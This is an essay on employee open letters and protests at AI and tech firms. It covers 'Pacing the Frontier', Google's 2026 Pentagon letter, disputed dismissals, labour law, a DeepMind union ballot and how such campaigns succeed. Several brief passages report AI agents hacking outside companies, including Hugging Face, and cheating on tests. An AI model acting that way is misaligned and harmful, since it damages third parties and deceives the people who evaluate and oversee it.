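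When signing carries less risk, a signature is weaker evidence of how strongly someone feels. An employee who signed in February was opposing a deal that her company was negotiating, whereas an Anthropic employee could have signed in July out of conviction, to please her boss, or because it took only a minute.

However, Anthropic's employees appear to have been under much less pressure to sign than OpenAI's were in 2023. About 90% of Anthropic's staff were not on the list on the first evening, so nobody stood out by being absent, as an employee would at a company where 97% had signed.

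Executives, unlike ordinary employees, can also change what their company does, but here they asked somebody else to act. Their request did not bind any of the companies to slow down, share information or spend money. Schulman said he would like AI companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

The executives' best defence is that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less cautious rivals, and that agreements between competitors might break antitrust law. Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Stephanie Chan of Google both mentioned the antitrust problem. This defence explains why the executives needed the government for a joint slowdown, but not why they could not begin the research on their own. A letter written only by staff might have asked each employer to pay for that research by a set date.

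Critics suspected self-interest. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argued that two seemingly contradictory AI industry letters pointed towards the same future. OpenAI supported both sides of that debate within days, since it also joined a Microsoft-led letter from 235 companies defending AI models that anyone can download. Some employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had similar worries. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" and opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many slowdown proposals would leave control of AI in a few hands.

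A commenter on thezvi's post thought that employee letters work when they pressure management, as at OpenAI in 2023, and that this one would fail because it targeted government policy. Another, who said they sometimes spoke to policymakers, replied that such letters were very useful because officials who are unsure what matters can point to credible public signals when they act. On the second view, the executives' names were an advantage, because an official could dismiss the concerns of a few hundred engineers more easily than those of the people who run the companies.

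Staff also gained support for arguments they make inside their companies. An OpenAI researcher who argues in a meeting that development is moving too fast can now quote her employer's statement that the world may need to slow it down.

### Later proposals and the White House accord

Around the time of the letter, Altman also said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He was discussing the break-in at Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents had hacked, and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

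On 3 September the state legislators behind three American laws on advanced AI called for a mutually agreed framework for pacing it, in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Their language resembles the employees'. They may have borrowed it, but the two groups could easily have reached similar conclusions separately, because the legislators justified their urgency by citing AI agents that had cheated on tests and hacked companies, which had also alarmed the employees.

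The White House published an accord of voluntary commitments on AI safety on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Nobody involved is known to have said that the employees' letter led to it. Four of the six companies had large groups of employees on the July list, but those four are among the biggest American AI developers and would probably have been invited anyway. The employees had also asked for an international effort, but all six companies were American.

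## Preparing for the employer's response

Managers can concede, delay, explain, ignore the letter, close the internal channels where staff talk, or discipline people. Employees who have not signed will watch the response and revise their guesses about how many colleagues will join and how signing might harm them.

### How each response changes expected participation

| Response | What a hesitant employee may conclude | Likely effect on expected participation |
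|---|---|---|
| Concede | The matter is settled, and speaking up worked | Falls for this letter, rises for the next |
| Delay | The decision is still open, or nobody is listening | Falls slowly as attention fades |
| Explain | Managers have good reasons, or weak ones | Falls if the reasons persuade people, rises if they do not |
| Ignore | The letter is too small to matter | Stays low among people who have not heard of it |
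| Close internal channels | She cannot tell what other teams think | Falls, because she sees fewer supporters |
| Discipline | Signing or organising could end her job | Falls if people are afraid, rises if they are angry |

A partial concession can end a campaign even if many signers remain unhappy. Suppose 100 people have signed a letter against a military contract, and 60 of them would settle for regular reports on how the customer uses the software. If the company promises those reports, the 60 stop campaigning. A colleague who would have joined if at least 50 people were campaigning now sees only 40 and stays out. Managers may be acting in good faith when they make such an offer, since it gives most of the signers something they wanted.

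An employer that asks for time may be sincere, because consulting lawyers and customers takes weeks. But if it signs the disputed contract in the meantime, undecided employees may see no point in adding their names. Organisers can ask to be answered by a set date and agree among themselves beforehand what they will do if the employer misses it.

Managers can explain their position in a meeting or a memo. At Google in 2018, a company meeting let employees hear one another object to Project Maven, and signatures on the open letter surged. A memo can give the same reasons without bringing critics together, but it gives managers less chance to answer objections.

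Closing an internal forum makes opposition look smaller than it is. If 10% of a company's 5,000 employees object to a contract, someone reading a busy forum might see dozens of them. Without the forum, an employee who objects may know only the views of her nine teammates. If objectors are spread at random, there is a 39% chance that none of the nine objects, and she may conclude that she is alone. Managers also lose a source of information about what their staff think.

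The effect of discipline depends on whether people understand the reason for it. The employee in the earlier example would sign only if her chance of dismissal was below about 3.8%. If her company dismissed three of 200 signers and said openly that signing was the reason, she might put her risk at 1.5% and sign anyway. If it dismissed three people for unclear reasons, she might put her risk at 5% and not sign.

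### Google's 2026 letter on classified work

Google employees had been objecting since February 2026, as the company negotiated with the Pentagon over classified use of Gemini, its main AI model. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* cites a DeepMind researcher as saying that senior managers repeatedly insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon and urged staff to trust them. Alex Turner, a DeepMind scientist who later criticised the contract in public, gives the same account in *Why I left Google DeepMind* and says managers largely ignored his warnings.

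If managers meant these assurances, they later changed their minds or lost the argument. Whether or not they were sincere, the assurances delayed organizing, because an employee who believed that Google would refuse had no reason to sign a letter asking it to.

On Monday 27 April employees sent Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They pointed out that classified networks are cut off from the internet, so Google could not see what the military did with Gemini or stop it. According to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), the organisers said Google had proposed contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. Employees thought these terms would be unenforceable because Pentagon policy forbids outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. They also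 wrote, in a passage quoted by Quartz (2026), that their objection to harmful applications "extends beyond" those two uses.

Press reports that day put the number of signatures between 560 and just over 600. The signers included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. About two-thirds gave their names, and the rest stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

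Google signed the contract the same day, or the next day by some accounts. Managers did not announce it, and staff learned of it from news stories shared in group chats, Transformer reported. In an internal newsletter on Monday, Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, had supported a "consensus" on lawful uses of AI without mentioning a deal.

Walker sent staff a memo on Tuesday but did not offer to reconsider. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days", according to *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*, a Financial Times report carried by FT中文网.

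A week later the letter had around a thousand signatures, according to an anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. If that figure is right, about 400 people signed after Google had already done what the letter opposed, so they can hardly have expected to prevent the contract. Some may have hoped to change its terms, and others probably just wanted their objection on record. Two people close to the campaign told the Financial Times that opponents were shifting their focus to transparency and better oversight, which Google could still grant.

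### Google's reasons for going ahead

Walker gave several reasons in his memo. He thought it was important to support national security "in a thoughtful and responsible way", and said that working with governments would help democracies benefit from the technology. He noted that Google had done classified work before, on cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and healthcare for veterans. He also argued that governments could run freely available AI models on their own systems, so a refusal by Google would not stop them from using AI. He restated Google's position on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but said the company would follow the approach of other major AI developers.

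His point about freely available models supports the contract less than it first appears, because the Pentagon would not have needed Gemini if those models had been good enough. His point about past work is stronger, since anyone who joined Google after 2018 joined a company that already worked for the military. The signers could reply that a general-purpose model can be put to more uses than a translation tool.

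Google could also argue that refusing was dangerous. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and then told defence contractors to stop using the company's products. A manager responsible for nearly 200,000 jobs might reasonably hesitate to risk the same treatment at the request of 600 people.

Google had not accepted every military project. *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, published by The Next Web, reports that the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms in February, after an internal ethics review. The letter came two months later, so it cannot have caused the withdrawal.

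### Why the staff had less influence than in 2018

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified use of Gemini, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | About 4,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of employees | About 5% | About 0.5% |
| Value of the contract | $15 million over 18 months | An extension of a $200 million contract |
| From press coverage of the letter to Google's decision | About two months | A day or less |

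Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened employees across the industry. Layoffs at other firms leave an engineer with worse alternatives to her current job, so her threat to leave is less credible.

Fear of layoffs cannot fully explain why the April letter fell short, however. In July 2026, union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections to Pichai with 4,500 signatures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Fear of losing their jobs had not stopped those employees from signing, and may have been why they did. This suggests that the April letter fell short partly because fewer people cared about it, or knew of it, than cared about their own jobs. DeepMind's researchers were also at less risk of layoffs than most,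 since the company had not laid off any of them in years, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

Laura Nolan also said that Google learned from Maven to restrict internal communication, and shut down many of its mailing lists and its internal social network, where the Maven campaign had begun with a post. Nolan is a critic of the company, and Google may have had other motives. In its 2019 guidelines, it had told staff to avoid political arguments that disrupted the working day. The closures left employees in 2026 with fewer places to discover that people in other departments agreed with them.

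Some employees had not heard of the letter, and many did not know about the contract. The DeepMind researcher blamed this on a lack of internal communication about either. A count of 1,000 may therefore understate how many would have signed if asked.

Google's rivals OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also accepted similar terms. Managers could therefore answer the charge that Google was behaving unusually badly, and engineers who wanted to avoid military work had fewer other employers to choose from. Anthropic, the main exception, was in court over the consequences of not accepting them.

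The rivals' contracts and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic probably explain Google's decision better than the low number of signatures does. Google signed so quickly that a few thousand more names that week would have had little chance to matter. Closed forums and poor communication better explain why the letter came so late and had so few signatures. Organisers facing a similar employer would need their own way to reach colleagues, such as a list of personal phone numbers, before negotiations begin.

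Some opponents eventually resigned, including Turner and then, in October, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had signed the letter by name. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. The BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

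When Liguori left DeepMind, she published its employment contract, which barred researchers for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend that clause for existing staff. So one departing employee may have won a concession that a thousand signers had not, though amending the clause would cost Google much less than giving up a Pentagon contract.

### Three disputed sets of dismissals

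Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa helped lead Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, whose 2019 letter to Jeff Bezos gathered more than 8,000 signatures. In January 2020, more than 350 employees publicly criticised Amazon under their own names, deliberately breaking its rule against speaking about the business without permission. Amazon did not dismiss them all, but in April it dismissed Cunningham and Costa, soon after they had criticised conditions in its warehouses and invited colleagues to an online discussion with warehouse workers.

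Amazon said the two women had repeatedly broken internal policies, and that the right to criticise working conditions did not exempt them from these. The women said Amazon was punishing them for speaking up for warehouse workers. Officials at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the American agency that enforces private-sector labour law, sided with the women in April 2021 and prepared to bring a case. Amazon settled that September, agreeing to pay lost wages and to notify staff that it could not dismiss people for organising.

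The dispute over Amazon's dismissal of two organisers was about what they had said and done after the climate letter. Neither side said they were dismissed for signing it, and thousands of signers kept their jobs. Amazon also lost Tim Bray, a vice president and well-known engineer, who resigned in protest at the dismissals.

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest Project Nimbus. Transformer describes Nimbus as a $1.2 billion contract supporting Israeli surveillance and military operations, while Google said the contract was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Police arrested nine protesters. Google dismissed more than two dozen people within days, and the protesters counted about 50 dismissals in all.

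Google said that the workers it dismissed over the sit-in had taken over office space and stopped colleagues from working, and that it had confirmed each person's involvement. The protest group said that some had only been standing nearby, and that Google was retaliating against dissent. Some of the workers complained to the NLRB. The dispute was over the sit-in and who had taken part. Google did not say it had dismissed anyone for signing a letter, and that was not the main allegation against it.

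OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that was investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Forlini (2026) reports both accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*.

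In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues gave their side in more detail. Wang had the executive's permission to use the account for recruiting and had asked for her access to be removed, but the IT department had not done so. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies, with senior managers' knowledge, on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from what he shared. All three denied leaking to the press.

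OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI has not published the evidence. It may have sound reasons, since the evidence could contain the same sensitive information, but without it outsiders cannot judge which account is right.

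Nobody involved has said that the three lost their jobs for signing a letter. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" adopted, but 394 OpenAI employees signed that letter and the company endorsed it. The three wrote their own letter only after losing their jobs.

The dismissals could still make the next letter harder to organise. The three said that employees who had thought contact with outside researchers was normal were "left guessing where the line is". Wang told former colleagues that they could be dismissed next unless they took a stand. Employees who believe her have reason both to sign a protest now and to keep quiet. OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing exactly what staff may share with outside evaluators, without discussing the three cases.

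In all three disputes, the people who lost their jobs had done more than sign a letter. This gives a hesitant employee some reassurance about dismissal, but not about milder retaliation, which seldom leaves a public record.

### What American labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees, with or without a union, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ordered a company to reinstate seven non-union workers who had walked out of a freezing machine shop. Two engineers who circulate a letter about pay or layoffs are exercising this right, and their employer may not punish them for it.

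The act excludes supervisors, whom it defines as people who use independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, promote or direct others, or who can effectively recommend such decisions. The courts also exclude managers who set company policy. Most of the 20 or more directors and vice presidents who signed Google's April letter were therefore probably unprotected, although their names impressed outsiders the most. A "team lead" may or may not be a supervisor, depending on what she actually decides. The act also excludes independent contractors.

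It is much less certain that the act covers a letter about how customers use a product. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the Supreme Court held that employees may seek to improve their lot through channels outside their workplace, but that some causes are too remote from their interests as employees to be protected. In *NLRB v. Electrical Workers* (1953) the Court had allowed a television station to dismiss technicians for disloyalty after they handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning their contract dispute.

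Google could argue that a letter about Gemini's military customers resembles the leaflets. Employees could answer that no working condition matters more to an employee than what she has to build. They would have a better case if the letter also asked for something plainly about their own work, such as the right to refuse a military assignment without penalty. But adding such a request only for legal cover could make the letter less focused, and organisers would need a lawyer's advice on whether it was likely to help.

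Legal protection also depends on the form of protest. Since *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), employers have been able to dismiss workers who seize their premises, so the Google employees who occupied offices took a greater legal risk than those who signed letters. The act also doesn't give employees a general right to reveal confidential documents, though whistleblower laws protect some disclosures about danger if they meet those laws' conditions.

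A worker has six months to file a charge with the NLRB. If she wins, she can get her job back with lost pay, but the NLRB can't fine the employer. Even a worker with a strong case may wait a long time. Cunningham and Costa waited 17 months for a settlement, and an open letter has usually succeeded or failed by then.

The NLRB was also unable to decide cases for most of 2025. It needs three members to do so, and it had too few after President Trump dismissed one of them, Gwynne Wilcox. An appeals court ruled that December that he could dismiss her. The Senate restored the quorum the same month by confirming two new members, but the term of another, David Prouty, ran only until 27 August 2026, and without a further appointment the board would again have too few. Without a quorum, its regional offices can still investigate charges and arrange settlements, but an employer can refuse to settle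 and wait. A worker should take this into account when she estimates what she would lose if she were dismissed.

### A union ballot in London

British employees of DeepMind have tried a route that does not require publishing their names. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions. Google declined but offered talks through Acas, the public conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The unions found the talks unproductive. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on 12 November they applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot binding on the company.

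A union official accused managers of treating the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who opposed one. Unlike an open letter, a ballot will also record how many staff are opposed.

Some supporters have kept their names out of the press. Two told Steinhorn, whose newsletter is sympathetic to them, that they had partly modelled themselves on Serbia's "faceless" student movement, which had no single leader. An employer cannot easily weaken such a group by dismissing one person. British law makes it automatically unfair to dismiss someone for joining a union or taking part in its activities, though this protection may not cover a letter that staff circulate on their own.

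However, a ballot may not let the unions bargain over the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, which the organisers want. DeepMind's lawyers maintain that the unions could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law largely supports the company, because compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both parties agree to more. The unions might win the vote and still have to persuade Google about military contracts, perhaps with another letter.

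British unions also have a new way to reach workers when internal forums are closed. Days after a new right of access to workplaces took effect, Google agreed to let the Prospect union recruit at its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

### Signs that the response is working

If the number of signatures stops rising, managers may have persuaded or frightened the remaining staff, everyone who agrees may have signed, or the letter may never have reached other offices. Organisers can find out by asking ten people in a department with few signatures. If seven have not heard of the letter, as could easily have happened at Google in 2026, the organisers need to publicise it before they worry about the employer's memo.

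Withdrawn names are a clearer sign, but the total can hide them. If 40 people sign in a week and 30 withdraw, the count still rises by ten, which looks like slow growth. Organisers should record withdrawals separately and ask each person why they withdrew, without pressing them to stay. Some may have been convinced by the company's explanation, which is a result managers are entitled to hope for. But if six people on one team withdraw the day after a meeting with their manager, they may have had less choice.

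A shift to anonymous signing suggests that people still agree with the letter but have become more afraid, and it shows up first among new signers. If 200 of the first 600 signers are anonymous, and then 280 of the next 400, the anonymous share rises from 33% to 48% overall, but to 70% among new signers. Some increase is normal even if the employer does nothing, because the boldest people tend to sign first. A sudden jump in the days after a dismissal or warning is harder to explain that way.

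## Judging whether a letter succeeded

After an employer responds to a letter, organisers are tempted to credit the letter with every later change they like, and managers to say they had already planned those changes. Five steps allow a fairer judgement.

1. Copy each demand from the letter itself, since press reports often simplify it.
2. Find the date on which the addressee decided on each demand. A decision that came before anyone knew of the letter cannot be a response to it.
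3. Grade each demand as granted, partly granted, refused or later reversed. Silence counts as a refusal once a stated deadline has passed, or once the addressee has gone ahead with what the signers opposed.
4. List rival causes, meaning anything else that could have produced the decision.
5. Check again after a year.

Boag and colleagues describe a letter from June 2018 that illustrates the steps. In it, 500 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement, and to stop providing infrastructure to Palantir, a data-analysis company, and other partners that helped American immigration enforcement. A year later, both demands would have been graded "refused", and employees were still emailing colleagues about Palantir in July 2019.

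In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software for a year, and in May 2021 it extended the suspension indefinitely. The first demand, initially refused, was therefore largely granted. The second was still unmet in 2025, when Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *AI Open Letter* described Amazon as a major provider of cloud services to Palantir.

Amazon's facial recognition ban had many possible causes. Researchers had found that such software performed worse on women and people with dark skin, and civil rights groups had campaigned against Amazon's product. Then the murder of George Floyd brought millions of protesters onto the streets, and IBM left the market shortly before Amazon acted. According to a study summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, research and advocacy fuelled pressure from workers, investors and the public,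 and together these changed several companies' practices. Boag and colleagues think years of activism gave Amazon a ready-made answer when the protests came. They may be right, but the employees' letter came two years before the ban and was at most one cause among many.

A single check after a year would have missed both this concession and the end of Google's ban on AI weapons, which lasted almost seven years. A letter's outcome is worth checking again whenever the addressee changes the policy the letter was about.

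### Keeping other effects separate

A letter may change the law, public debate or later organising even if the addressee refuses every demand. These effects should be listed separately from the response to the demands, because otherwise almost any letter could be called a success. In 2020 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) reports that Microsoft ignored this demand but banned police use of its facial recognition software the following month. The signers may have welcomed the ban, but their demand still counts as refused.

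Some signers care more about these other effects than the concession. A senior software engineer who signed the 2025 Amazon employee letter on AI said that one aim was "to show our colleagues that many of us feel this way", according to eWeek's *Amazon Workers Warn Rapid AI Push Risks Jobs, Climate, and Democratic Norms*. Organisers could test whether they achieved this by asking colleagues, before and after the letter, how many others they thought shared their concerns.

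The evidence for an effect on later organising is stronger. Tan and colleagues found that when technology workers took part in social activism, labour activism over matters such as pay became more likely at the same company six months to a year later. Their data cover activism in general rather than letters alone, and a regression cannot fully rule out a common cause, such as managers who anger staff over both social issues and pay. Given the delay, a month after a letter is too soon to judge whether it led to a union.

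### Five more letters

In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. About 1,400 employees signed a letter that month asking for more transparency and a role in reviewing the ethics of the company's projects. They did not ask Google to cancel Dragonfly. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes two anonymous employees who circulated the letter and complained that opposing one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November hundreds of employees signed a second letter that demanded cancellation, and in July 2019 a Google executive told the US Senate that the company had ended the project.

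Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, counts the cancellation of Dragonfly as a success for worker activism. The November letter did succeed, but the August signers' main demand, a role for employees in ethics reviews, was still unmet when the project ended. Members of Congress, human rights groups and Google's own privacy staff had also opposed Dragonfly. Jack Poulson, a senior scientist, resigned over what he called a "forfeiture of our values".

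In February 2019, Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset for the US Army, stop all weapons work, and appoint an outside ethics board. They objected to technology meant to increase soldiers' "lethality". Nedzhvetskaya and Tan record 290 signers out of more than 130,000 employees. Satya Nadella refused within days, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies.

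In 2021, two years after Nadella rejected the letter, the Army ordered production of the headsets in a deal worth up to about $22 billion. Microsoft ran into technical problems, and in 2025 it handed the programme to Anduril, a defence start-up. Someone who checked only whether Microsoft still made the headsets would credit the letter with this change.

In 2019, more than 8,000 Amazon employees asked Jeff Bezos to cut the company's carbon emissions, end its use of fossil fuels and stop helping oil companies find new deposits, according to Fortune (2020). They also supported a shareholder resolution asking the board to report on its climate plans, but 70% of shareholders voted against it in May. In September, the day before a planned employee walkout, Bezos announced the Climate Pledge. Amazon promised to reach net zero carbon by 2040, ten years ahead of the Paris Agreement, and to use only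 renewable energy by 2030.

Given the timing, employees probably influenced the announcement, though the walkout may have mattered more than the letter. Amazon was also under pressure from investors and a worldwide climate strike. It partly granted the first two demands and refused the one about oil companies.

Amazon has not yet broken its climate promise, since the main deadline is 2040, but the letter's signers asked for lower emissions and emissions have so far risen. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the group behind the letter, says the company's annual emissions have grown by roughly 35% since 2019. Amazon says it has matched all its electricity use with renewable energy since 2023. Both statements could be true, because deliveries and construction also produce emissions.

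**Amazon and AI, 2025.** Amazon employees returned to the subject in late November 2025 with a letter to Andy Jassy, now the chief executive, and his senior team. More than 1,000 employees had signed it, all anonymously, when Paoli (2025) reported on it in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI*. Over 4,000 people outside the company have signed in support.

The signers objected that Amazon was neglecting its climate goals to build data centres, pressing staff to use AI while planning to employ fewer of them, and helping to build a surveillance state. They wanted clean energy for all data centres, a say for non-managers in how Amazon uses AI, and no AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. Amazon responded by defending its climate and AI investments (Shibu, 2025, *Amazon Employees Say Its AI Strategy Threatens Jobs and the Environment*), which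 amounts to refusing the demands.

On 16 July 2026, over 100 Google employees rallied outside the company's headquarters while union leaders delivered a petition with more than 4,500 signatures. The employees wanted a fairer layoff process, according to 商傳媒's *Google員工連署籲提高裁員透明度 逾4,500人支持改善資遣制度* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, although the phrase "layoff protections" in most headlines could suggest that they wanted to stop layoffs. They asked Google to guarantee severance at least as good as in early 2023, offer voluntary exits before forcing anyone out, and stop using quotas in performance ratings. They also asked for the option to take severance as extra months of employment, which would keep their health insurance and work visas going while they looked for another job.

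A member of Pichai's staff agreed to pass the petition on. The organisers gave Google two weeks to reply, and it had not formally answered by 21 July. The union says Google has offered voluntary exits to more than 70,000 workers since the campaign began, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026). If so, Google had partly met one demand before it received the petition. The campaign may deserve some credit, but voluntary exits also help a company shrink without the bad publicity of layoffs. Google denies that it has rating quotas, which makes it hard to judge whether the demand about quotas succeeded.

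### Eleven letters side by side

| Letter | Signers | Share of workforce | Addressee | Threat in the letter | Result | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | 5% | Chief executive | None | Partly granted | Maven work ended in 2019; weapons ban reversed in 2025 |
| Google, Dragonfly, August 2018 | About 1,400 | 2% | Management | None | Refused, though Google later cancelled the project | Cancellation has held |
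| Microsoft, HoloLens, 2019 | 290 | 0.2% | Chief executive and president | None | Refused | Microsoft gave up the programme in 2025 for other reasons |
| Amazon, climate, 2019 | Over 8,000 | 1% | Chief executive and board | None | Partly granted | Pledge stands; emissions have risen |
| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | 747 | 97% | Board | Resign and join Microsoft | Mostly granted | Altman still in charge three years later |
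| Right to warn, 2024 | 13 | 0.5% of OpenAI (current staff only) | AI companies | None | Partly met at OpenAI, much of it before the letter | OpenAI expanded its policy in 2026 |
| Amazon, AI, 2025 | Over 1,000 | 0.07% | Chief executive and senior team | None | Refused | Check in late 2026 |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Nearly 900 | Under 0.5% | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | None | Partly granted at OpenAI, mostly refused at Google | Check in spring 2027 |
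| Google, classified work, April 2026 | About 600, later 1,000 | 0.5% | Chief executive | None | Refused | Check in April 2027 |
| Google, layoffs, July 2026 | Over 4,500 | 2% | Chief executive and three other executives | None reported | One demand partly met; no formal answer by 21 July | Check in July 2027 |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,324 | Roughly 10% of Anthropic, 3% of OpenAI | US government | None | Unclear; a voluntary accord followed | Check in July 2027 |

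The shares of employees who signed are rough, and they depend on who counts as a possible signer. Amazon employed over 600,000 people in 2019, most of them in warehouses and delivery. The share of its office staff who signed the climate letter was probably several times higher than 1%.

### Conditions that might explain success

Letters signed by a larger share of employees have mostly had better results. Employees won the most at OpenAI, where almost everyone signed. They got some of what they wanted after the letters on Maven, Dragonfly and the climate, which between 1% and 5% signed. The HoloLens letter, Amazon's AI letter and Google's letter on classified work were each signed by 0.5% or less, and all three failed. But the layoff petition was signed by a larger share than the climate letter and brought no prompt answer. In 2019 hundreds of employees at GitHub, a company far smaller than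 Google, asked it to drop a contract with the American immigration authorities. More than 700 outside developers supported them, but GitHub kept the contract.

The share of employees who sign may also depend on the letter's chance of success. If employees sign more readily when they think they can win, a high share partly reflects a prediction of success by people who know the company.

Belfield argued that AI workers had succeeded because employers badly needed them and could not easily replace them. Estimates of the number of people with the right skills ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. AI workers also seemed willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful to society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

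This fits Maven and OpenAI well, but not Google's 2026 letter. Many of that letter's signers were from DeepMind, whose researchers have some of the most sought-after skills in the industry. Belfield expected the workers' advantage to shrink if universities trained enough new specialists, but a shortage of specialists cannot help signers if their employer doubts they will leave. A few people can also have great influence when work stops without them. Boag and colleagues give the example of a pork factory where the workers who unloaded the pigs could halt the whole production line. Few engineers are in that position, since software usually keeps running for some time after they stop work.

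A credible threat may help a letter succeed, but the evidence is thin. Only OpenAI's staff put a threat in their letter, and they won more than anyone else in the table. Amazon is a counterexample. Its employees had met each new return-to-office rule with walkouts, open letters and threats to quit, according to Fortune (2024). Jassy still raised the requirement again, to five days a week from January 2025. He may have thought that few would actually leave, or have been content to lose those who did.

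Counting actions beyond the letters themselves, all four of the more successful campaigns involved some prospect of lost labour. Some Google employees resigned over Maven and Dragonfly, for example, and Amazon staff planned a walkout over the climate. But Google employees also resigned over classified work, and the company kept its contract. Most of them left after Google had signed, too late to affect the decision.

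The organiser Jane McAlevey, quoted by Boag and colleagues, says that "High concession costs require high power," but a concession Google made in April 2019 cost it almost nothing. Employees and outside supporters had asked the company to remove a think-tank leader from its new AI ethics council, in a letter for which Nedzhvetskaya and Tan record 2,556 signatures. Google dissolved the whole council within days.

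The rule is less helpful when a demand costs little money but reduces managers' control. Amazon could easily afford to consult junior staff about AI, and any AI company could afford to publish a whistleblowing policy, yet several companies did neither. OpenAI's directors, however, gave up their own seats. An employer's agreement to a demand doesn't show that the demand was minor, so a fair test has to estimate how much the employer would give up before the outcome is known. Organisers have to make this estimate anyway.

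At OpenAI, senior executives and a director signed the employee letter, which weakened the board. Senior people also signed Google's letter on classified work, but the company went ahead with the contract. A split in leadership seems to matter most when the dissenters have a vote on the decision or can take the staff with them.

Outsiders also learn about some leadership splits and not others. The details of OpenAI's split came out largely through a lawsuit. Managers at Microsoft may have disagreed just as seriously in 2019 without a court making it public, so the lack of recorded disagreement is weak evidence that they were united.

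A company can refuse more easily when its competitors do the same. In December 2016 technology workers began signing a pledge not to help build a registry of Muslims, which Donald Trump had said he would introduce. The pledge gained 2,843 signatures. Twitter was the only large company that had already refused, but Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others followed, and each refusal made the next one easier. None of these companies had a contract to lose. In 2026 most of Google's rivals had accepted the Pentagon's terms, which put pressure on Google to accept them too.

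Google let the Maven contract lapse even though Amazon and Microsoft were willing to do military work, and Microsoft kept the HoloLens contract eight months later despite Google's example. Rivals' choices seem to affect how much a company loses by refusing a contract, but not to determine whether it refuses.

A campaign's date may partly explain its outcome. Three of the four campaigns that won something substantial took place in 2018 and 2019. Boag and colleagues observe that in 2017 and 2018 a vocal 1% to 3% of workers could sometimes win through publicity, and that companies have since learned to wait out bad press. Abdalla adds that companies now retaliate more and write contracts that they cannot cancel in response to worker pressure. These changes would explain why the Maven campaign's methods worked less well in 2026, but not why Microsoft refused so firmly in February 2019, when the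 tactic was still new.

### What researchers have counted

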